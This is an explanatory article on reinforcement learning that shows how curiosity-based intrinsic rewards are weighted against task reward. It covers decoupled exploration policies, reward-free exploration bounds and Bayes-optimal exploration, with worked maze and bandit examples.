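# Combining intrinsic motivation with reward maximisation in reinforcement learning

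## Task reward, intrinsic reward and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. Designers choose the reward so that collecting it means doing the task, for example by giving one point for winning a game or for each empty can a robot brings in. This is the task reward, which many researchers call extrinsic reward.

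Many agents also receive an intrinsic reward, which is based on the agent's own experience regardless of the task. It might measure how unfamiliar a situation is, or how badly the agent predicted what would happen next. Engineers use it as a stand-in for curiosity. They usually add it to the task reward, with a weight set by hand, and have the agent maximise the total. The task reward already encodes what the designer wants, so it is not obvious why adding an intrinsic reward should help.

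### Reward, return and value

At each time step the agent observes the state *s* of its environment, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability of receiving reward *r* and new state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s* is p(s′, r | s, a). If these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for the theory.

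The agent tries to maximise its return, the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. The value function v_π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows policy π. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy Bellman's optimality equation:

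v\*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v\*(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. Take a maze with one exit, a reward of 1 for leaving, 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.9. The square beside the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. An agent that knows these values can reach the exit by always moving to the adjacent square with the highest value, then leaving.

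A learning agent starts without them, and usually without the probabilities p either. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). In the maze, if all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent happens to reach the exit, and until then no direction looks better than any other. So the agent has to explore, which means acting to learn about the environment even when another action might bring more immediate reward. The simplest way to explore is to take a random action now and then. In a long maze, random steps may take a very long time to reach the exit, which is the practical reason for giving the agent some reward along the way.

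The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't specify where a reward comes from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the learning algorithms work the same way whether a reward signal is intrinsic or extrinsic. This made it easy to bring in the idea of intrinsic motivation from psychology.

### Curiosity in animals and people

Clark Hull's theory of drives, influential from the 1940s, traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Anything else could become rewarding only by repeatedly preceding food or relief. Some animal behaviour didn't fit this theory. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach a new one. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical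 puzzles without any external reward. Barto, following the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, credits Harlow with the first use of the term "intrinsic motivation".

A follower of Hull could answer that animals find exploring rewarding because it has led to food in the past. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such association. A learned reward also loses its effect unless the animal keeps encountering the original reward, whereas the chance to explore continued to motivate animals without this reinforcement. Robert White and Daniel Berlyne, two psychologists who gathered this evidence, concluded that curiosity is as primary as hunger. Both sides agreed that exploring helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether an individual animal seeks novelty for its own sake or because of what novelty has brought it. Researchers have since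 had much the same disagreement about machines, using equations.

*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a chapter on experiments that Deci published in 1971, follows modern usage in reserving "extrinsic" for motivation that is contingent on a reward and "intrinsic" for behaviour out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. Ryan and Deci's review, *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), adds that extrinsic motivation can reflect outside control but also a person's genuine self-regulation.

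Engineers have often used "intrinsic" to mean "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan call this a confusion in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, because whether a motive is intrinsic depends on the kind of reward, regardless of where it originates. They give the example of a child doing homework. If the child works to avoid punishment by the parents, the motive is external and extrinsic. If the child works because good marks might lead to a dream job, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. The motive is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the maths problem the way others enjoy a video game.

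Oudeyer and Kaplan follow Berlyne in calling a motive intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information (what the agent expected with what it saw, or the present with the past), regardless of what the information means. A drive to find surprising situations is intrinsic by this definition, whatever the surprise is about, but a drive to find food is not, even though hunger arises inside the body. A robot's reward for keeping its battery charged is also internal but not intrinsic.

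Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. An animal's nervous system produces all of its reward signals, so they are all internal in that sense. He suggests a continuum based on how directly an activity affects survival and reproduction. Eating affects them directly, while play affects them through a long and uncertain chain of consequences. People tend to use the word "intrinsic" for activities nearer the play end.

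### The first curious machines

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, a program that predicts how the environment will respond. His earlier design rewarded the agent whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so an agent that found random events would keep watching them forever. The 1991 version instead rewarded change in the reliability of the predictions, so that an event the model could never learn to predict should earn no reward in the long run. In a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

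The same paper contains an early form of the sum. At each step the agent received r(t) = r_ext(t) + Δo_C(t), where r_ext is any external reward and Δo_C is the change in confidence in the model's predictions. The second term has no coefficient, so its weight is one.

The link to Harlow's and Deci's research came later, when Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the psychologists' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation and built an agent meant to learn reusable skills before a task required them. The agent acted in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. An agent that has to start by finding the light switch needs fourteen actions to make this happen.

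The designers marked changes in light and sound as salient. When such an event happened, the agent received a reward equal to a constant times (1 − P), where P is the probability that its own model had assigned to the event, so less expected events earned more. The agent returned to the light switch repeatedly, became good at using it, learned to predict the result, and then stopped seeking it out. It built harder skills from easier ones. With intrinsic and task reward together, the agent needed fewer steps between task rewards than with task reward alone. The algorithm included the intrinsic reward in the value estimates that guided the agent's overall behaviour, but not in the estimates for individual skills.

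### Five kinds of intrinsic reward

Many more designs have appeared since then, though a few basic formulas recur. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compares 24 of them and sorts them by what they measure: the agent's predictions, the spread of states it visits, or the connection between its choices and what follows.

- Visit counts. A common form is r_int = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*. The first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Where states are too numerous to count, an estimate of how densely past experience covers that region does the job.
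- Prediction error. Here r_int = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖², the squared distance between the next observation the agent predicted and the one it got. Random network distillation changes the target. One network has fixed random weights, a second network learns to copy its output, and the reward is the copying error ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖². The error tends to be large in places the second network has rarely trained on, so it works as a measure of novelty.
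- Information gain. Entropy, H = −Σ P ln P, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and equals zero when one outcome is certain. The reward is the drop in entropy of what the agent believes about its environment, r_int = H(before) − H(after). In practice many systems train several models and use their disagreement as a substitute.
- Empowerment. This is max_{p(a)} I(A; S′), the largest mutual information the agent can create between its actions and the states that follow. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If four moves lead reliably to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits. If every move leaves the agent stuck in the same corner, it is zero.
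- State or action entropy. A state-entropy reward is r_int = −ln d(s), where d(s) is the share of its time the agent spends in state *s*, so rare states pay more. An action-entropy reward is −ln π(a|s), which pays the agent for keeping its choices varied.

Visit-count rewards shrink as experience accumulates, and so does information gain in an environment that stays the same. Empowerment depends on the layout of the environment, so a well-connected room gives the same reward on the thousandth visit as on the first. The shrinking rewards also cause a small technical problem, because Bellman's equation, as written above, assumes that the reward probabilities for a given state and action stay fixed. The reward 1/√N(s) violates this assumption unless the state includes the count.

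### Adding the two rewards

The weighted sum is

r(s, a, s′) = r_task(s, a, s′) + λ r_int(s, a, s′)

Here r_task and r_int are the task reward and intrinsic reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a*, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight. The agent maximises the return of *r* as if it were a single reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the sum as λ r_int + (1 − λ) r_ext, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so the two forms are equivalent except when λ = 1 in the second, which removes the task reward. A weight of 0.2 in the second form corresponds to 0.25 in the first.

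λ works as an exchange rate. Task reward may come in game points, information gain in bits and prediction error in squared differences between pixels, and λ decides how many of one are worth one of the other.

Suppose the agent in the maze stands at a junction. The exit is one step to the left and gives a reward of 1. One step to the right is a side room that gives only a count bonus, λ/√N, and the agent must return through the junction to leave. Leaving at once is worth 1. Visiting the room first delays the exit by two steps, which discounts the exit reward to 0.81, so the detour is worth λ/√N + 0.81 and is better whenever the bonus exceeds 0.19. With λ = 1, that holds for only the first 27 visits. With λ = 0.1, the agent never enters the room, even if the room contains a reward much larger than the exit's. If the room gave a fixed bonus of 1 instead, an agent with λ = 1 would go in and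 out forever.

Intrinsic and task rewards can also be used without adding them together. Keller and colleagues, for example, train one policy on intrinsic reward and a separate policy on task reward.

### Exploring and pursuing a goal

Intrinsic reward corresponds only loosely to exploration, and task reward only loosely to goal-directed behaviour, meaning action aimed at an outcome the agent already values. An agent that takes occasional random actions explores without any intrinsic reward. Conversely, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a reward for familiarity, C divided by the prediction error, which is intrinsic by their definition and keeps an agent where it can already predict everything. They also quote Berlyne on people who explore for extrinsic reasons, seeking information to solve a practical problem or to gain the social status that erudition brings. And an agent that plans a long route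 to an unvisited room to collect an intrinsic bonus is pursuing a goal in every formal sense.

The formula for the sum doesn't specify whether curiosity is a second goal, a means to the first, or part of a single objective. If it is a second goal, λ expresses a preference, and poor performance on the task would not show that preference to be mistaken. If it is a means, the correct bonus for looking into the side room is the task reward the agent will later earn from what it learns there, and λ becomes something to calculate. If both terms belong to one objective, that objective should determine their relative weight, and nobody should have to set it by hand.

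## The case for keeping curiosity separate from the task

Most reinforcement learning researchers treat intrinsic reward as a tool for gathering data, not as part of the agent's final goal. On this view, they don't need a theory that derives curiosity from the task or combines the two in one objective. Four arguments support this view, though they don't all lead to the same design.

### Four reasons

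The first argument is that changing the reward function changes the problem, because a Markov decision process includes its reward function. The agent that walks in and out of the side room forever, because the room gives a fixed bonus, has perfectly solved a problem nobody wanted solved. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) calls a policy biased in this sense for as long as the bonus stays above zero.

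Researchers also judge agents on task score alone. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 100,000 episodes. After every 1,000, they ran each agent for eight episodes using the actions it rated highest and recorded only the task return. Curiosity adds nothing to this score, so an agent can drop it after collecting the data without scoring lower.

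Keeping curiosity separate is also convenient, because a designer can pick any measure of novelty and add it to the reward of any learning algorithm. But this is an argument for separating only the *definition* of curiosity, since adding the two rewards in a weighted sum mixes them as soon as learning starts.

The last argument is that an agent can reuse what it learns through curiosity. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) point out in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that the set of things an agent can bring about does not depend on what it intends, and they regard knowledge of that set as useful for many tasks. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that designers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they hoped. An agent that starts learning from scratch after every adjustment wastes a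 great deal of data.

How far a designer should take the separation depends on which of these arguments matters most. In practice there are three degrees of it.

### One policy trained on the sum

In the standard approach, the agent adds the intrinsic and task rewards after each step and stores the sum in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. A single policy both collects this data and learns from it. This arrangement takes the least compute because there is only one policy to train.

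One of two weaknesses that Whitney and colleagues identify is that a count bonus biases the policy for a long time. The theory behind these bonuses guarantees convergence to the best policy only if the bonus is large and fades slowly. They demonstrated the bias in a 40-by-40 grid with a single goal, giving every learner 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy so that finding the goal was no longer the difficulty. A standard deep version of Q-learning quickly settled on the best route, while the same algorithm with a count bonus kept wandering.

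The other weakness is slow adaptation. The bonus for a state shrinks with every visit, but the buffer still holds totals computed with the old bonus. Suppose the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. An experience stored on the first visit still carries a bonus of 1 after a thousand visits, when it should be about 0.03. An agent that updates its policy only between episodes may also go to the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode, long after the novelty has gone. Schäfer and colleagues add that results depend heavily on the weight λ and on how fast the bonus decays.

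### Two policies that share data

The next step is to train two policies on the same experience. In the design by Schäfer and colleagues, the exploration policy still maximises the weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic bonus, and it chooses all the actions during training. The exploitation policy, which the researchers evaluate, learns from the recorded experience using only the task reward, so the bonus can distort only the choice of data.

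Whitney and colleagues go further and train their exploration policy on the bonus alone. They recompute the bonus whenever they need it, so it never goes stale, and they update this policy more aggressively than would be safe for the task policy. To act, the agent multiplies the two policies together:

β(a|s) ∝ π_task(a|s) · π_explore(a|s)

Suppose the task policy gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, while the exploration policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the agent goes right about 69% of the time. If the task policy gave right a probability of zero, the agent would never go right, however novel that side was. The reward no longer includes the weight λ, but the designer still has to balance the task against exploration by setting a temperature in the exploration policy, which controls how sharply it prefers novel actions.

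They tested this on four simulated control tasks and on harder versions of them with sparse rewards and a restricted starting position. They compared it with soft actor-critic, a strong standard algorithm that explores only by keeping its actions varied. Adding a bonus to the reward badly hurt soft actor-critic on two of the original tasks and made no difference on the other two. On the harder versions it helped twice and hurt twice. The two-policy agent did about as well as plain soft actor-critic or slightly better on the original tasks, and learned much faster on the harder ones. They tried four bonus sizes for the weighted sum and kept the best, so the comparison was reasonably fair. They also built a case where their method is slower, a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start. An agent making small random movements finds that goal quickly, while one trying to cover the whole corridor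 tends to miss it.

Schäfer and colleagues found more mixed evidence in two small environments. In DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, the agent reaches the reward only through an unbroken run of moves to the right, so exploring also leads it towards the reward. In Hallway, the agent must walk to a goal and stay there, even though there may be unexplored squares beyond it. In some of the harder tasks, the separate exploitation policy reached high returns after up to 40% fewer episodes than the best agent trained on a sum. In other tasks, agents trained on the sum did better. On a DeepSea grid of size 20, the best of them averaged 0.74 over training, compared with 0.42 for the best decoupled agent. Decoupling made performance less sensitive to λ in DeepSea, but in Hallway every method still needed careful tuning.

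The main drawback, apart from having to train a second policy, is that the exploitation policy must learn from actions chosen by the exploration policy. One correction is to weight each experience by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. If the exploitation policy would choose an action with probability 0.9 and the exploration policy chose it with probability 0.01, that experience gets a weight of 90 and can destabilise learning. Schäfer and colleagues saw drops in performance that appeared to coincide with unstable weights like these.

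In one of their experiments, they removed task reward from the exploration policy entirely. In a small DeepSea grid, the exploitation policy still learned to solve the task, even though the exploration policy that collected its data never achieved high returns. In a harder Hallway task, the two policies diverged and learning suffered. Penalising the difference between them reduced the problem, but the penalty partly couples the two policies again and adds its own coefficient.

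Exploring with a separate policy does not require an intrinsic reward. First-Explore, a meta-reinforcement-learning method, also trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, but uses only task reward.

### Exploring before there is a task

Two policies that share data still learn at the same time, with the task known from the start. The separation is most complete when the agent does all its exploring before the task is revealed.

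In an early demonstration by Gregor and colleagues, an agent practises reaching many different end points reliably, which is a form of empowerment. One network is the policy, and a second network predicts each action given where the agent ended up. The intrinsic reward for a step is the log of the second network's probability for the action minus the log of the policy's own. The reward is therefore high if the end point reveals which action the agent chose, and zero if it reveals no more than the policy's own probabilities did. In a 25 by 25 grid divided into four rooms, an agent moving at random rarely got through the narrow doors. The trained agent went straight through them and could reach about 400 distinguishable end points.

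To test the agent on a task, the researchers used a 15 by 15 version of the grid. The agent first practised without a task. The researchers then placed a reward at one location and trained the same policy on r = r_int + 30 r_task, a weighted sum with λ = 1/30. Agents that had practised learned to collect the reward significantly faster than an agent trained on task reward alone. The researchers call this a proof of principle, and the experiment supports no more than that. It used only one reward location, and the comparison agent had neither the practice nor the continuing bonus, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The practised agents had also spent more time in the grid overall.

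Jin and colleagues turned the idea into a formal problem and worked out what it costs. In the exploration phase the agent sees states and actions but no task reward. In the planning phase it receives a reward function, perhaps one chosen by an adversary, and must produce a nearly optimal policy without taking another step in the environment. Their algorithm works like this:

1. For each state and each time step, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and use an existing algorithm to learn policies that get there.
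2. Repeatedly pick one of these policies at random, run it and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When a task reward arrives, compute a policy from the estimated probabilities.

The method ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect any return. The same dataset can then be used for any number of reward functions. However, the agent needs roughly S times as many episodes as it would to learn a single task with a known reward, where S is the number of states. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this factor. It arises because a guarantee for every possible reward requires the agent to estimate the whole distribution over next states, while a single known reward only requires it to estimate their expected future value.

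A designer rarely needs to prepare for every possible reward, and preparing for a limited set of tasks takes far less data. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the later tasks come from a fixed list of moderate size, exploring without seeing the rewards takes about as much data as learning one known task, provided the designer demands a very small error. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent that knows all M reward functions in advance can learn them together with about log M times the data needed for one. In an environment with 100 states and 20 tasks, if we ignore constants and smaller logarithmic factors, learning the tasks one at a time takes 20 times as much data as learning a single task, learning them together takes about 3 times as much, and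 preparing for every conceivable task takes 100 times as much.

Knowing the list of tasks in advance also removes a start-up data requirement. In Li and colleagues' results, with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, this requirement dominates until the permitted error in the return falls below about 2 × 10⁻¹², on a scale that runs up to 20. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises that threshold to about 0.0005 with a new algorithm. Chen and Zhang's method has no start-up requirement, but its agent uses the task rewards to decide where to explore, concentrating on the tasks whose values remain most uncertain. So the theory supports gathering data once for many tasks, but gives much less support to hiding the tasks while the agent gathers it. All these results assume a finite set of states with a separate estimate for each,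 so they do not apply to learning from camera images.

### World models as the thing to keep

The evidence for richer environments is experimental. A two-phase agent can carry its data, policy or world model into the second phase, and recent work has concentrated on the world model. One reason is theoretical. Richens and colleagues (2025) linked sufficiently general goal-directed behaviour, under formal assumptions, to having implicitly learned a model of the environment, so an agent that will face many goals might as well build the model first.

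Keller and colleagues kept exploration separate from the task when they tested their 24 intrinsic rewards. They used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policies on experience imagined inside it. They trained the model on data collected by the exploration policy. The task policy could learn from recorded task rewards, but those rewards did not affect the model or the exploration. In 25 simulated body-control tasks, where the agent sensed its joints directly, many of the intrinsic rewards produced task policies as good as those of an agent trained on task reward throughout. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting in which later achievements build on earlier ones, the best intrinsic reward produced a task policy that reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained on task reward throughout.

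They then tested how much the world model helped on its own. They discarded the task policy, its value estimates and its reward predictor, kept the world model and the stored experience, and let the agent practise the task. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps, 6.2 times as many, to reach 15.8. The best pretrained agent used an intrinsic reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life.

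Those figures leave out the initial 5 million steps of exploration. Including them, pretraining took 5.5 million steps to do what ordinary training did in 3.1 million on a single task. After the exploration, learning the task took about 2.6 million fewer steps than ordinary training. If other tasks in the same world gave similar savings, two tasks would together save more steps than the exploration used. Reuse is therefore a good argument for separate exploration only when an agent has more than one task to learn.

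Keller and colleagues varied how long the task policy trained inside the fixed model before it began practising in the real environment. In a walking task, more training inside the model helped throughout. In Craftax, ten times as much improved the initial score but made later learning worse, and a hundred times as much made later learning significantly worse without improving the initial score further. The policy had probably become specialised to the parts of the game the model already represented well. This is a reason to carry over the model and retrain the policy, whereas Gregor and colleagues had carried over the policy itself.

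*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes a similar order of development for a layered agent, which would learn motor skills through exploration before it pursued any goals. The experiment is only planned and has no results yet.

### Separate values in one agent

Some agents, such as household robots, have to learn while they work, without a separate practice phase. For these agents, some researchers use ideas from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several rewards, keeps a separate value estimate for each, and trades them off only when it chooses an action.

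Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, keep one estimate, Q(s, a), of future task reward and another, U(s, a), of future exploration reward. The agent chooses

π(s) = argmax_a [ Q(s, a) + κU(s, a) ]

where κ ≥ 0 is the weight on exploration. Expected totals add up, so for any given policy Q + κU is exactly the value under the weighted sum with λ = κ. What changes is that the designer can alter κ at any time without retraining. Setting it to zero stops the agent exploring at once. An agent trained on the sum can't do this, because the bonuses it has collected remain mixed into its single estimate.

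Their experiments mostly measure this advantage. In a small taxi game, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, the researchers stopped exploration once the agent had passed a target score in five test episodes in a row. The agent with separate estimates took 111 episodes on average to get there, and the one trained on the sum took 242. Afterwards the first scored 0.08 on average and the second −33. The setup put the second agent at a disadvantage, since its exploration stopped before it could unlearn the old bonuses. Whitney and colleagues also tried separate value estimates for the two rewards, with a single policy that maximised the sum of the estimates, and in their control tasks this never beat the ordinary bonus. Separate estimates seem to help mainly when the agent or its designer uses the option to drop one.

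A sum has another drawback when some needs are urgent, because enough curiosity can compensate for any amount of harm. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, give the example of a drone that runs out of battery while looking for new charging stations. Their agent combines its values with a formula that makes shortfalls very costly:

V = −Σ_k exp(−(V_k − c_k))

Here V_k is the value for objective *k*, and c_k sets its priority. Suppose health has a priority of 5 and curiosity 0. One plan has a value of 0 for health and 10 for curiosity, while another has a value of 4 for each. With a plain sum, the first plan wins by 10 to 8. With the formula, the first scores about −148 and the second about −2.7, so the agent chooses the second.

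In a 7 by 7 grid with places to recharge and places that cause damage, the agent using the plain sum had a significantly negative energy total 97% of the time. With the priority formula, this happened 2% of the time, and the agent still found the valuable locations. In a larger grid, the rates were 97% and 10%. The gap was probably this large partly because the curiosity reward depended on the share of time spent in each state, so it did not necessarily fade as experience accumulated. A smaller weight on that reward might have prevented at least some of the plain sum's failures.

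Palm and Schwenker (2019), in *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations*, argue that no fixed weighting of motives could be right, because an animal's needs change from hour to hour. They suggest giving each motive an urgency that rises steadily and falls when its reward arrives: dw/dt = a − b·r, where w is the urgency, r the reward, and a and b are constants. Curiosity is then one motive among others, such as hunger, and either can direct behaviour for a while. They add that an agent pursuing one motive usually also explores in ways that serve the others, as when a search for food turns up water, which would reduce the need for a dedicated exploration bonus. The paper is a perspective article and reports no experiments. A designer also has to choose its urgency rates, as with κ and the priorities c_k.

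## The view that curiosity follows from maximising reward under uncertainty

A designer who keeps curiosity separate from the task has to decide how much exploring is enough, by choosing a weight, a temperature or the length of a practice phase. On another view, the task reward already determines how much the agent should explore. Exploring now can increase the task reward an agent collects later, and an agent that can work out by how much needs no other reason to explore. It would look into the side room of the maze because it expects more reward that way, which is also why it walks down a corridor towards the exit. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trace the mathematics of this idea back to work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959.

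### Planning through learning

A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities in Bellman's optimality equation, but it can start with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in. After every step it updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and the result is called its posterior, or belief.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process includes this knowledge in the state:

- A state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where *s* is the physical state and *h* is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far.
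- The reward for an action is its average reward over the possible environments, weighted by the posterior given *h*.
- An action leads to a new physical state and a longer history, with probabilities averaged in the same way.

The actions and the discount factor stay the same. The agent's uncertainty about its environment now appears as chance inside a process whose probabilities it knows, so Bellman's equation applies again. If the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about where its actions lead, the equation is:

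V\*(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, b) V\*(s′, b′) ]

Here *b* is the belief that follows from the history, and *b′* is the belief after the agent has also seen *s′*. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) uses a version with a fixed number of steps, in which the belief is a table of counts. Suppose the counts for an action are 4 for moving left and 2 for moving right. The agent gives moving left a probability of 4/6, which rises to 5/7 if it does move left. Since *b′* is on the right-hand side, the value of an action accounts for what the agent would learn from it and how it would use that knowledge.

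Researchers call a policy that solves this equation Bayes-optimal. It specifies an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm, including when to explore. The equation contains no reward for information. The agent explores exactly when exploring raises its expected return, even if it gives up immediate reward to do so. It leaves other things unexplored, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that reducing all uncertainty indiscriminately is not optimal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The best policy is to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, even though this makes the first race slower.

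### A safe arm and an unknown arm

The simplest problems of this kind are bandits, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which arm to pull. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.6 per pull. An unknown arm pays the same amount on every pull, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The agent has N pulls, and later pulls count as much as earlier ones.

A single pull reveals which kind of arm the unknown one is. If it is good, the agent keeps pulling it and collects N. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing for the first pull and 0.6 for each of the other N − 1. Testing the unknown arm first is therefore worth

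0.3N + 0.7 × 0.6(N − 1) = 0.72N − 0.42

while always pulling the safe arm is worth 0.6N. With three pulls, testing is worth 1.74 and the safe arm 1.80, so the agent should leave the unknown arm alone. With four, testing is worth 2.46 and the safe arm 2.40, so it should test. It should also do so immediately, because each pull of delay costs 0.12.

An agent that knew from the start which arm was better would collect 0.72N on average, so having to find out lowers the average total by 0.42. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, for this reason, a Bayes-optimal policy generally scores below the best policy for a known environment.

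An agent that ignores what it might learn expects 0.3 from the unknown arm and 0.6 from the safe one, so it never tests the unknown arm. A designer could correct this by adding a bonus for testing on the first pull, equal to what the information adds to the remaining pulls. Those pulls are worth 0.6 each without the information and 0.72 on average with it, so the exact bonus is 0.12(N − 1), which is 0.36 for 4 pulls, 1.08 for 10 and 11.88 for 100. After the first pull there is nothing left to learn, so the bonus should be zero. No constant bonus is right for every horizon, because with a bonus below 0.3 the agent never tests, and with one above 0.3 it tests even on its last pull, when the information is useless.

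The value of the information also depends on what the agent can do with it. If the good version of the unknown arm gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, a pull would still provide 0.88 bits of information, and a reward for information gain would be just as large. But the agent would return to the safe arm whatever it found, so the information would be worth nothing.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

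Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the same reasoning with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5, and the bush has a 10% chance of providing food worth 150 per step and otherwise provides none. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600.

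Common algorithms such as Q-learning do not evaluate plans like this one. Lidayan and colleagues model them as "certainty-equivalent", meaning that the agent chooses the policy that would be best if its beliefs never changed again. The caterpillar could stay on the weed for 420, move to the bush permanently for 280, or go back and forth for −100, so it stays. It leaves out the plan worth 600 because that plan depends on what the caterpillar finds. In their account, intrinsic rewards are popular because they make up for this missing value.

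They divide the value of a state in the Bayes-adaptive process into two parts:

V\*(⟨s, h⟩) = [ V\*(⟨s, h⟩) − V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩) ] + V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

The part in brackets is the value of information, the extra return a Bayes-optimal agent can expect from *s* because of what it has learned, compared with being in *s* with its initial history *h₀*. The last term is the value of opportunity, the worth of *s* under the initial beliefs. This is high for a place near a known goal and low for the edge of an icy cliff. Watching television makes the history longer, but its value of information is zero if nothing on the screen helps the agent get more reward.

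This value of information can be smaller than the bonus in the two-arm example, because an agent that still has its initial beliefs can learn later. If *m* pulls remain, an agent that hasn't tested the unknown arm can test it at an expected loss of 0.42. Averaged over the two possible results, the value of information is therefore the smaller of 0.12*m* and 0.42. The larger bonus, 0.12(*N* − 1), is correct for an agent that would otherwise never test the arm.

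Lidayan and colleagues also prove a lemma about regret, the return an algorithm loses by not being Bayes-optimal:

regret = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( V\*(s̄_t) − Q\*(s̄_t, a_t) ) ]

Here s̄_t is the pair of physical state and history at step *t*, and a_t is the action the algorithm estimates to be best. Q\* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally from then on. The expectation is over what happens when the algorithm runs. The total loss is the sum of the losses from each choice. With ten pulls in the two-arm example, the best policy is worth 6.78 and always choosing the safe arm is worth 6. Each safe pull loses 0.12 while five or more pulls remain, 0.06 when four remain, and nothing when fewer remain. Six losses of 0.12 and one of 0.06 add up to the difference of 0.78.

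An intrinsic reward therefore helps when it makes the agent choose an action with a higher true value, even if the reward is inaccurate. For example, with ten pulls, any bonus above 0.3 on the first pull works as well as the exact bonus of 1.08.

Lidayan and colleagues then classify existing rewards by the part of the value they signal. Some of the rewards they discuss are:

| Reward | What it signals | When it misleads |
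|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Value of information in unfamiliar states | There is an endless supply of new but useless sights |
| Prediction error | Value of information in events the agent predicts badly | Events are random, so they stay unpredictable |
| Information gain | Value of information about how the environment works | Much of what the agent can learn is irrelevant to the task |
| Action entropy | Value of information from trying more actions | The bonus is so large that the agent acts too randomly to get anywhere new |
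| Penalty for surprise | Low value of opportunity in unpredictable places | Unpredictable places are safe |
| Points during a game | High value of opportunity when ahead | Points alone do not decide who wins |

They put empowerment in both categories. Empowerment is based on the mutual information between actions and results, which equals H(A) − H(A | S′), the entropy of the actions minus the uncertainty about which action led to the result. The first term encourages the agent to try varied actions, which signals value of information. The second penalises situations where actions no longer have distinguishable effects, such as being caught by a predator. These situations signal a low value of opportunity.

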